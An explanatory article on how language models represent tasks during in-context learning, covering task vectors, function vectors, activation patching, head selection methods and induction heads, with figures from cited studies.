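# How language models represent a task that no single input token states

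## What it means for a task to be in the prompt but in no token

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers learned in training). A model given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" will usually answer "light", although the word "opposite" is not in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". Each worked input-output pair is called a demonstration, and the final input, which the model must answer, is called the query. A model given only such pairs "must infer the implicit relationship" between them, as Todd, Li and colleagues write in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). A task representation is any internal state of the model that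 encodes which task it is doing.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in-context learning more broadly, to mean that a model's predictions generally improve as a text goes on, so that the 500th token is on average easier to predict than the 50th. Work on task representations mostly uses the narrower sense, in which the model picks up a specific task from a few demonstrations.

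### A relation belongs to the pairing

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In the prompt "big → large, small → little, fast →", each output is a synonym of its input, so the right answer is "quick". Swapping the two outputs gives "big → little, small → large, fast →", which contains the same tokens, but the right answer is now "slow". With other words, the same swap leaves no obvious relation, as when "hot → cold, up → down" becomes "hot → down, up → cold". Researchers use prompts with randomly re-paired inputs and outputs, called shuffled-label prompts, as a control because they keep the words but lose the relation.

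A prompt is a list of N demonstrations and a query, [(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q], and the task is a function t such that yᵢ = t(xᵢ) for every demonstration. If we don't know which output goes with which input, several functions usually fit the two lists, and the pairing determines which one is the task.

Giving every token a score and adding the scores up cannot reliably detect synonyms, even if the scores depend on position. Putting the two synonym demonstrations in both possible orders gives two prompts, and doing the same with the two antonym demonstrations gives two more. Across the two synonym prompts, "large" appears once as the output of the first pair and once as the output of the second. The same is true across the two antonym prompts, and every other word also appears in the same positions in both sets. The scores of the two synonym prompts therefore add up to the same total as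 those of the two antonym prompts, so no cut-off can have both synonym prompts above it and both antonym prompts below. This is the exclusive-or problem. The relation is in the prompt but in no token in the sense that it depends on a combination of tokens, which no sum of their separate contributions can express.

### How a transformer brings the tokens together

Although no single input token states the relation, a model may still gather it at a single position deeper in the network. The design of current language models makes this quite natural.

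That design, the transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list of numbers at a given layer and token position is an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running activation at every position, the residual stream. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the residual stream at the last token after layer l is

h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + Σ_j a_(l,j)

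Here h_(l−1) is the residual stream as the previous layer left it, m_l is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately, and a_(l,j) is the output of attention head j. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Formulas of this kind usually omit normalisation steps, which complicate the picture somewhat. The additive form lets researchers split the final state into the contributions of single components, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of language models.

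Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head compares a vector computed at the current position with vectors from earlier positions and turns the strength of each match into a weight. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's residual stream. Different parameters in the head determine which positions it draws from and what information it transfers.

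Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, consider a transformer with no layers. It cannot move information between positions, so it predicts the next token from the current token alone, and the best it can learn is how often one token follows another. At the end of "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" the current token is the arrow, which would be the same in a prompt about capitals or colours. In a full-sized model, attention heads must have brought any information about the relation between the paired words to that arrow.

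Hendel and colleagues found signs of the relation at the final arrow. They took the activation there from an intermediate layer and checked which vocabulary words it made most likely. The top ten included "English" for French-to-English prompts and "capital" for country-to-capital prompts, along with many unrelated words and fragments. The words that describe the task "never explicitly appeared in the context".

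### Carrying a task and using it

A list of favoured words shows that information is present at a position, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. Most of the methods in this field are designed to test whether it does.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train, without changing the model, to predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The property might be which task a prompt demonstrates. A successful probe shows that this information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may never use it, and Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak.

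Patching and ablation intervene in the model. Patching tests whether an activation can produce an effect. Researchers replace an activation in one run with an activation from another run and see how the answer changes. For example, they might run a model on "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", copy the activation at the final arrow, and put it in place of the activation at the arrow in "fast →", a zero-shot prompt (a query with no demonstrations). If the model now answers "slow", where it did not before, the transplanted activation caused the change. In ablation, researchers test whether the model depends on a component by setting the component's output to zero or to an average value and seeing which abilities suffer.

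Both methods require far more computation than a probe, and interventions can produce artefacts. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one site at a time generally cannot test whether the effect of one component stays the same when another changes. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two newer Qwen models, the interaction that the theory predicted was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when the experimenters patched both sites together. An effect measured for one attention head alone is therefore uncertain evidence of what the head does in combination with other components.

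### A worked example with numbers

How well one demonstration identifies the task depends on which other tasks it fits. For example, a hypothetical ideal reasoner is given the prompt "2 → 4, 3 → 9, 5 →" and considers only four rules: doubling, adding two, squaring and tripling. Before it sees any demonstration, it gives each rule a weight of 1/4.

The demonstration 2 → 4 fits doubling, adding two and squaring, but not tripling, which would give 6. The demonstration 3 → 9 fits squaring and tripling, but not doubling or adding two, which would give 6 and 5. For the query 5, doubling gives 10, adding two gives 7, squaring gives 25 and tripling gives 15.

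| Demonstrations in the prompt | Rules that still fit | P(10) | P(7) | P(25) | P(15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 → 4 | doubling, adding two, squaring | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 → 9 | squaring, tripling | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 | squaring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the prompt "2 → 4, 3 → 9, 5 →", the candidate rules are squaring, doubling, adding 2 and tripling. The first demonstration alone fits the first three rules, so 25 is no more likely than 10 or 7. The second alone fits squaring and tripling, so 25 and 15 are equally likely. Only squaring fits both demonstrations, so together they make 25 certain. Swapping the outputs gives "2 → 9, 3 → 4, 5 →", which fits none of the four rules.

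The arithmetic is a small case of a formula from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A "concept" is a candidate task. The formula averages the predictions of all candidate tasks, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. With four rules, the integral becomes a sum of four terms. Each demonstration either leaves a rule's weight unchanged or sets it to zero, and the reasoner rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Xie and colleagues studied artificial training text in which every document has one hidden concept. They proved that a perfect predictor of that text will converge on the right concept as demonstrations accumulate, provided the concept differs enough from the others.

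Real models depart from this ideal. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave five models the full probabilities of an invented world with eight classes of protein, along with the results of experiments, and asked how likely each class was given those results. Without written reasoning, all five gave probabilities far from the correct ones. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too high or too low a probability. With reasoning switched on, the three models that have a reasoning mode came close to the correct probabilities on the version of the problem that has a simple solution. A model could therefore answer "25" to the number prompt even if its probabilities differ considerably from those in the table.

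This ambiguity is common in ordinary language tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build prompts around it in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. "Let: let" fits both "put the verb in the past tense" and "copy the word", while "make: made" fits only the past tense. "Menu: menu" could be a translation into French or a copy, and "soldier: soldat" shows that the task is translation. Their ambiguous prompts contain two ambiguous demonstrations for every one that identifies the task.

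A model may be unable to state a rule even when the demonstrations fit only that rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, wrote prompts with 100 or 200 labelled examples and checked that only one rule in the family they allowed fitted the examples. The four models they tested often classified new cases accurately but described the rule wrongly, typically by adding irrelevant attributes. A correct answer is evidence that something in the model tracks the task well enough to answer, but it doesn't show whether the model represents the rule as a person would write it.

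### What a reader can tell from single tokens

The separate tokens don't contain the mapping from inputs to outputs, but they do give a good deal of other information. "Apple", "Lime" and "Corn" are foods, "Red" and "Green" are colours, and the arrows set the format. Someone who noticed only this would still guess "Yellow" for corn, and would guess it just as readily if the prompt read "Apple → Green, Lime → Red". In the number example, the digits and arrows on their own give very little indication that the task is squaring.

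Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated four aspects of a set of demonstrations: the mapping from inputs to outputs, the kind of text that serves as input, the set of possible outputs, and the format. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, they replaced the correct outputs with random ones from the same set, and performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the real output labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly, and replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They concluded that the models relied much less on the mapping than people had assumed.

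That conclusion holds best for tasks whose outputs more or less name the task. A film review followed by "positive" or "negative" calls for a judgement of sentiment, even if the label is wrong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) removes this help by using arbitrary tokens, letters or numerals as labels. Models still did better with these labels than with randomly assigned ones, so they can pick up a mapping that the outputs themselves don't reveal. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on a mixture of six tasks such as antonyms and capitals, counting only queries that it got right with ten intact demonstrations. It answered 39.1% of these correctly when the labels were shuffled and 5.5% with no demonstrations. The subject, format and possible outputs evidently account for some of the model's accuracy on these tasks, and much of the rest depends on how inputs are paired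 with outputs.

### Attribution and oversight

A task that exists only in the combination of a prompt's parts complicates two practices. Prompt attribution divides responsibility for an answer among parts of the prompt, but the share to assign to "2 → 4" is unclear when it raises the probability of 25 by 1/12 without the other demonstration and by 1/2 with it. Prompt-based oversight means judging or governing a model's behaviour by reading its prompt or writing instructions in it. A reviewer who checks a prompt piece by piece may find every piece harmless and miss the task that the pieces specify together.

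## Extracting a task from a model's activations

In 2023 two research groups independently found that they could extract a task from a model's activations on one prompt and make the model perform it on another. Hendel and colleagues copied the whole activation at the last token before the answer and called it a task vector. (Researchers also use that name for a direction in the space of a model's weights.) Todd and colleagues added up the outputs of a few attention heads and called the sum a function vector. Either vector can make a model answer with opposites, capitals or plurals even when nothing in the new prompt indicates that task. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found other vectors that do this as well or better, some built from different heads and some trained from scratch. A vector that makes a model perform a task is therefore not necessarily the one the model ordinarily uses.

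### One activation in place of the demonstrations

Hendel and colleagues began with a hypothesis about how in-context learning divides up. Let S stand for the demonstrations, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the answer that a transformer gives to both together. In principle the answer could depend on S and x in any way. A model might, for instance, find the demonstration whose input most resembles the query and adapt its output, without ever forming a general rule. The hypothesis is that the computation has two parts:

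T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

The learning part, A, computes a list of numbers, θ, from the demonstrations alone. The application part, f, works out the answer from θ and the query, without using the demonstrations. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", θ would encode something like "name the item's colour". Under this proposal, the first L layers compute θ at the final arrow and the remaining layers apply it.

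An ordinary run doesn't keep the two parts separate. The final arrow comes after the query, so early attention heads can mix information about "Corn" into θ, and later heads can still read the demonstrations. The experiment closes both routes in three steps:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and save the activation at the final arrow after layer L. This activation is θ.
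2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone.
3. When the second run reaches layer L, replace the activation at its arrow with θ and let the remaining layers finish.

The second prompt contains no demonstrations, so any information about them must come from θ. Because θ comes from a prompt about plums, information about corn can reach the arrow only above layer L, through attention to the position of "Corn". If the model answers "Yellow", θ and the query were together enough to produce that answer.

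The experiment tested seven open models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with single-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word, forming a plural or naming a capital. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all seven, and the researchers used separate examples to choose the layer L for each model. The patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with a baseline of 10–20% for the query alone.

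The individual results behind these averages vary widely. In LLaMA 13B, θ raised accuracy at turning "go" into "going" from 0.00 to 0.96, the same as with demonstrations. In Pythia 2.8B, accuracy at English-to-Spanish translation rose only from 0.10 to 0.26, far below the model's 0.76 with demonstrations. Occasionally, patching worked better than demonstrations. When the task was to give the next letter, GPT-J's accuracy was 1.00 with patching and 0.86 with demonstrations.

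θ also had to be reasonably stable to count as a representation of the task. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task lay closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks, so the particular words in the prompt had only a limited influence.

So far the later layers had no alternative to θ, because the second prompt contained no demonstrations. A conflict test put them back. The model received demonstrations of one task while the researchers patched in the vector of another, and the injected task usually won:

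| Demonstrated task | Injected task | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The patch overwrote whatever the early layers had gathered at the arrow about the demonstrated task. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, so the test shows that they mostly don't reconstruct the task from them. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary run, where θ and the demonstrations specify the same task and the later layers might use both.

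Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain how the model computes θ or how the later layers use it. They also thought more complex tasks might need more than one vector, and later work has found such tasks.

### Building a vector from attention heads

A task vector contains everything the model has stored at the arrow, including details about punctuation, position and the dummy query. Todd and colleagues first tried to remove such details by averaging the last token's activation over many antonym prompts. When they added this mean to the activation in zero-shot prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find something more effective, they searched in four steps for the attention heads that bring information about the task to the last token.

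The first step is to record what each head normally contributes during a task. For head j in layer l and task t, the mean output at the last token is

ā_(l,j)(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ_(p in P_t) a_(l,j)(p)

where P_t is a set of prompts that demonstrate the task. They used 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each. The prompts have different queries, so averaging removes much of what is specific to any one of them.

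The second step tests whether this mean output helps when the demonstrations are uninformative. The researchers run the model on a shuffled-label prompt p̃, replace the head's output with its mean from the intact prompts, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer y. This change is the causal indirect effect:

CIE_(l,j)(p̃) = f(p̃ | a_(l,j) := ā_(l,j)(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model assigns to y given the prompt, and ":=" marks the replacement. For example, if the model assigns "light" a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled antonym prompt ending in "dark →", and the replacement raises this to 0.16, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06.

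The third step averages the effect over shuffled prompts and over tasks, giving the average indirect effect:

AIE_(l,j) = (1/n) Σ_t (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_(p̃ in P̃_t) CIE_(l,j)(p̃)

For GPT-J this average covers n = 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each. The heads with the highest scores form a set H, and the last step adds up their mean outputs to make the function vector:

v_t = Σ_((l,j) in H) ā_(l,j)(t)

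The set of heads H is the same for every task, and only their mean outputs change. It contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B, a larger model from 2023. For most tasks, including more than ten heads improved GPT-J's results only slightly. The chosen heads attend most strongly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which show what the task does to its inputs. Each head has a weak effect on its own, and even the strongest in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average.

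Researchers use the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, usually about a third of the way through the layers, so that h_l becomes h_l + v_t. Hendel's patch instead replaces the existing activation.

The choice of control prompt affects which heads end up in H. A head that passes on only the format would probably score low, because the shuffled prompt already has that format. The procedure favours heads that restore the relation between inputs and outputs.

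### What the vector adds to a prompt

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on shuffled-label and zero-shot prompts for six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
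| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Selecting heads made a large difference, as adding the plain average activation instead brought GPT-J to just 9.5% accuracy on zero-shot prompts. The function vectors also worked on 34 further tasks, with zero-shot accuracy averaging 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

These scores count only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% is its accuracy on those queries, not on all queries. The scores therefore measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. When the researchers included the other queries for GPT-J, accuracy dropped slightly on a few tasks.

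With shuffled labels, GPT-J reaches 39.1% accuracy from the subject, format and possible outputs alone, and adding the vector raises this by 51.7 percentage points. On zero-shot prompts, the vector adds almost the same amount, 52.0 points, but final accuracy is 33 points lower. Even wrongly paired demonstrations evidently give GPT-J something useful that the vector lacks. In Llama 2 70B, the two final accuracies differ by only 13 points, so its vectors come closer to replacing the demonstrations.

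The vectors also work outside lists of examples. Todd and colleagues inserted words into ordinary sentences, added the antonym vector at the last token and at each token that GPT-J then generated, and checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. The vector raised the rate from 0.3% to 67.7% for "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". It also raised the rate from 2.4% to 52.7% for "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", even though that prompt calls for a synonym, as in "erroneous can be understood as a synonym for correct". With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes continued in French after translating the word, so the vector can induce more than the one-word task it was extracted from.

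Task vectors and function vectors scored highly on a few models in 2023, but they don't work well in all transformers. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested steering methods, including these two, on up to 36 models from 14 families. They report that many models did not improve and some got worse. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) presents evidence that the two kinds of vector capture similar representations, but in its experiments function vectors did not work on zero-shot prompts in Google's Gemma 3 models.

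### Is the vector just a bundle of words?

A capitals vector might only raise the probability of "Paris", "London", "Madrid" and other capitals, while the query determines which one the model outputs. If so, the vector would encode a list of likely outputs, not the relation between a country and its capital.

Researchers can examine the vector by decoding it into the words it makes most likely. In LLaMA 13B, Hendel and colleagues found words that described the task, such as "English" and "capital", which never appeared in the prompts. Other models gave less readable results. GPT-J's vector for "-ing" forms decoded to "getting", "storing" and "working", which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task, and Pythia 12B's French-to-English vector favoured words like "in" and "and". Todd and colleagues found a similar mixture in GPT-J's function vectors. The capitals vector decoded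 to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", the antonym vector to "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", and the English-to-French vector to nonsense.

Decoding cannot show whether those words are what makes the vector work, so Todd and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from its words. If D(v) is the probability distribution that a vector decodes to, and Q_k is the distribution of the original function vector restricted to its top k words, the rebuilt vector is

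v̂_k = argmin_v CE(Q_k, D(v))

Cross-entropy (CE) measures how badly one distribution matches another. The optimisation searches for any vector that favours the same words by the same amounts as the function vector, and the vectors it found matched nearly perfectly. If a function vector only encoded which words to favour and by how much, its replacement should work equally well.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from whole vocabulary |
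|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For most tasks, matching the top 100 words was far from enough. The main exception was capitals, where a list of cities does seem to provide much of the effect. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens recovered most of the accuracy for antonyms and French, but this only weakly supports the word theory, because 50,000 probabilities should constrain GPT-J's vectors of 4,096 numbers quite tightly whatever they encode.

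The answers that a vector promotes also depend on the query. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the query "South Africa" with the capitals vector, the log probabilities of the tokens that begin "Pretoria" and "Johannesburg" rose by 4.7 and 4.2. "London" and "Moscow", which are among the vector's own top words, rose by 1.3 and 1.1. The later layers evidently combine the vector with the country to promote suitable cities.

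A related theory treats the vector as a fixed step from one word's embedding to another's. Such steps can describe some relations, but not antonymy. If v is a step that turns every word into its opposite, then

big + v = small and small + v = big

Adding the equations gives 2v = 0, so v would leave every word where it was. Approximate steps fail too. For "big" plus v to land nearer to "small" than to "big", v must cover more than half the distance towards "small", but getting from "small" back to "big" requires v to cover more than half the distance in the opposite direction. The days of the week form a longer loop with the same problem. Given "Sunday" alone, GPT-J repeats it, but it answers "Monday" with a next-item vector and "Saturday" with a previous-item vector. The vectors must therefore rely on further computation in the model.

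A task vector extracted from the small model GPT-2 encoded only the kind of answer required. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) used their own method to extract a vector for the task of naming capitals, then injected it into 120 zero-shot prompts. The model named a capital city every time but almost never the right one. Vectors from larger models produce correct answers, so either those vectors contain more information or the larger models can do more with it.

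Results from newer models cast further doubt on the word theory, though they involve a somewhat different kind of vector. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) subtracted a model's average activation on zero-shot prompts from its average activation on prompts with demonstrations. Across 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, even vectors that raised accuracy above 90% decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "oman". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task. However, every template in these experiments names the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors may partly strengthen an instruction that the prompt already contains.

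Todd and colleagues also found that their vectors lost nearly all effect when added in the last third of the layers. A vector that directly made certain words more likely should work there too, so they concluded that the middle layers must first process theirs. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly by gradient descent, and some still improved accuracy when added late in the model, though less than when added early. Late layers can therefore use some vectors, but the extracted function vectors seem to need processing by earlier layers first.

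### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks in a regular way, arithmetic on them should produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Copying the first item gives "Italy", naming the first item's capital gives "Rome", and copying the last item gives "France". From the vectors for these three tasks they built one for naming the capital of the last item:

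v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

The subtraction is meant to cancel "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". If it works, the new vector should make the model answer "Paris". For each model, the table compares accuracy with ten demonstrations, with a vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, and with the new vector. These scores include all queries.

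| Task on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |
| Present to past | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.60 / 0.68 |

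In GPT-J, the composed vector for capitals was four times as accurate as the extracted one and more accurate even than giving the model demonstrations. For French, the composed vector was less accurate than the extracted one. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work when the model selects a word from the list and transforms it in separate operations. That could explain some of the successes, but the capitals result reverses in Llama 2 13B, where the extracted vector scored 0.73 and the composed one 0.37. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector was again more accurate. Which vector is better therefore depends on the model, and even a good composed vector may only be usable for one pair of operations.

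### Other ways to choose and weight heads

The function vector gives each selected head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero. The selection also tests heads one at a time, so it does not account for interactions between them, as Yang and colleagues point out.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, let an optimisation choose the weights. They gave every head its own weight and built a separate vector for each layer:

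v_l(t) = Σ_j w_(l,j) · ā_(l,j)(t)

Here ā_(l,j)(t) is again a head's mean output on prompts for the task. GPT-J has 448 heads, so each task has 448 weights to learn. Gradient descent adjusts these weights to make the right answers to shuffled-label prompts more probable, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Because the method only reweights head outputs, it can amplify, shrink or reverse them, but it can't add a direction that no combination of the heads in that layer supplies.

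On zero-shot prompts, with no filter for queries that the model could already answer, the learned weights usually improved GPT-J's accuracy by a wide margin:

| Task | Function vector | Task vector | Learned head weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 35.2% | 29.6% | 53.5% |
| English to French | 23.4% | 25.4% | 53.5% |
| Person to occupation | 4.3% | 8.1% | 36.3% |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
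| Finding the place name in a sentence | 37.9% | 27.2% | 27.3% |

The learned weights came first in 29 of 30 comparisons across 15 tasks, and the one exception was on the place-name task. Some of this advantage presumably comes from training on right answers, and some from adding a vector at every layer. The older methods scored low. An average over six well-chosen tasks hides cases like sentiment, where neither a function vector nor a task vector got any answers right in this test.

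Saglam and colleagues also tested numerical tasks on small transformers that other researchers had trained to infer functions from example points. These models predict poorly on prompts longer than those in their training, and a vector that encodes the function should restore their accuracy. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions but otherwise failed, whereas the learned weights reduced errors to roughly their level on prompts of the lengths used in training. The weights ranged from about −3 to 3 with no recognisable pattern, and showed no sign of the small, distinct group of heads that the function-vector method suggests.

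Adler and colleagues kept a small group of heads but chose it differently. They first estimated what each head writes on average when it processes a given token, such as a colon, in a large collection of ordinary text. They call this estimate the head's mean field. For prompts that end in a colon, they then took the head's average output over demonstrations of a task and subtracted the mean field:

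r_(l,j) = average of a_(l,j) over task prompts − mean field of head (l,j) at ":"

The heads with the longest r behave most unusually during the task. Once the mean field is known, finding them takes one run of the model per prompt and no shuffled prompts, whereas the causal method has to patch each head in turn.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the two selections shared only two or three of their ten heads. The causal method chose heads in layers 12 to 15, while the mean-field method chose heads mostly in layers 6 to 9. Neither selection was reliably better. When Adler and colleagues added up the raw outputs of the selected heads, the causal selection scored 0.91 on capitals and 0.47 on past tenses, while the mean-field selection scored 0.01 and 0.96. For antonyms, subtracting the mean field from the outputs raised the causal selection's score from 0.57 to 0.82, the best result for that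 task. In GPT-J, the two selections shared four to seven heads and performed equally well.

Researchers can also look for heads whose output stays similar when the same task is presented in a different format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports almost no overlap between the top 20 heads by this measure and the top 20 by causal effect. Which heads "carry the task" thus depends a good deal on the selection criterion. Different criteria agree more in GPT-J, where researchers did most of the early work, than in Gemma-2-2B.

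### What a working vector proves about an ordinary run

If a model fails at a task on zero-shot prompts but succeeds on many different queries once a vector is injected, the vector is sufficient to supply what was missing, and the layers above the injection point can use it to produce answers. This result shows what the vector can do in a particular model, at a particular injection point and with a particular kind of prompt.

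It doesn't follow that the model forms the same vector when it reads demonstrations. The trained vectors of Yang and colleagues make this especially clear. Their method starts with a zero-shot query and adjusts a vector θ to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

where y is the right answer to the query x. The model sees no demonstrations at any point in the training. On an average of seven datasets, the resulting vectors beat both task vectors and function vectors at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and in early layers they matched or exceeded ordinary in-context learning. They even worked when added at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last. A model can evidently respond to many vectors that it may never produce itself.

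Extracted vectors are more likely to reflect what happens in an ordinary run, because they are built from activations recorded in ordinary runs. But the function vector adds some of those activations at a different layer from the one that produced them. One of the ten heads in GPT-J's set is in layer 24, and the standard procedure adds its output at layer 9. In an ordinary run, layers 10 to 23 don't receive that output at the last token. Todd and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding each head's mean output at its own layer instead. On shuffled-label prompts, the results were the same for all six tasks. On zero-shot prompts, they were similar for most tasks, though worse for French and better for past tenses. The effect therefore doesn't depend on adding the outputs early, at least for these tasks.

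A function vector also differs from an ordinary run because it is averaged over 100 prompts containing a thousand demonstrations in total, while an ordinary run has only ten. The average may be a cleaner version of what each prompt produces, or it may contain information that no single prompt supplied in full. Task vectors avoid this ambiguity because each comes from one prompt, and Hendel's task vectors still retained most of the models' accuracy.

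GPT-J did better at the next-letter task with a patched vector than with demonstrations, and nearly twice as well at naming the last country's capital with a composed vector. In those cases the injection did more than reproduce the model's usual computation, which is also a reason not to treat a run with an injected vector as the same process as an ordinary run.

Even if an injected vector is identical to one from an ordinary run, the ordinary run might not need it. Suppose two groups of heads each bring the whole task to the last token. Injecting either group's output into a zero-shot prompt would restore the answer, but removing either group from an ordinary run would change nothing, because the other would still supply the task. Injection gives the same result whether or not such a backup exists, so researchers have to ablate heads while the demonstrations are still in the prompt to find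 out which ones an ordinary run needs.

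## Copying an answer, recognising a known task, learning a new one

A model can answer a prompt with demonstrations in at least three ways. It can copy an output already in the prompt, recognise a task it learned in training, or learn a new rule from the demonstrations. The injection experiments of 2023 only partly distinguish these. When a model answers "Paris" to a zero-shot prompt after a capitals vector is injected, it has not copied "Paris" from that prompt. But its training data contained many capitals, so the vector may only select a task the model had already learned.

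A list of false sums can separate copying, recognising and learning, because each leads to a different answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) uses the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=".

| What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Copies what followed an earlier "=" | 3 or 5 |
| Recognises addition | 6 |
| Learns "add, then add one" | 7 |

The prompt works as a test because 7 is not among the outputs shown, and because the familiar task and the demonstrated rule give different answers. Most experiments on in-context learning meet only the first condition, and quite a few meet neither.

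### How an induction head copies

Induction heads are the best-understood copying mechanism in language models. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and that each name is a single token. Olsson and colleagues describe two attention heads in different layers that together complete the name:

1. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it and adds to the residual stream the information that this token was "Ada".
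2. At the second "Ada", the induction head compares the current token with the information stored at earlier positions. "Lovelace" matches, because "Ada" came before it.
3. The induction head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more probable as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore detect induction heads with a sequence of random tokens, r₁, r₂, and so on, that appears twice in a row. If r′ᵢ is the second occurrence of rᵢ, a head's induction score is

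score = average over i of a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of its attention that the head gives, at the repeated token, to the token that came next the first time. A score close to 1 means that the head attends to almost nothing else.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers throughout training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in the same period the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the in-context learning.

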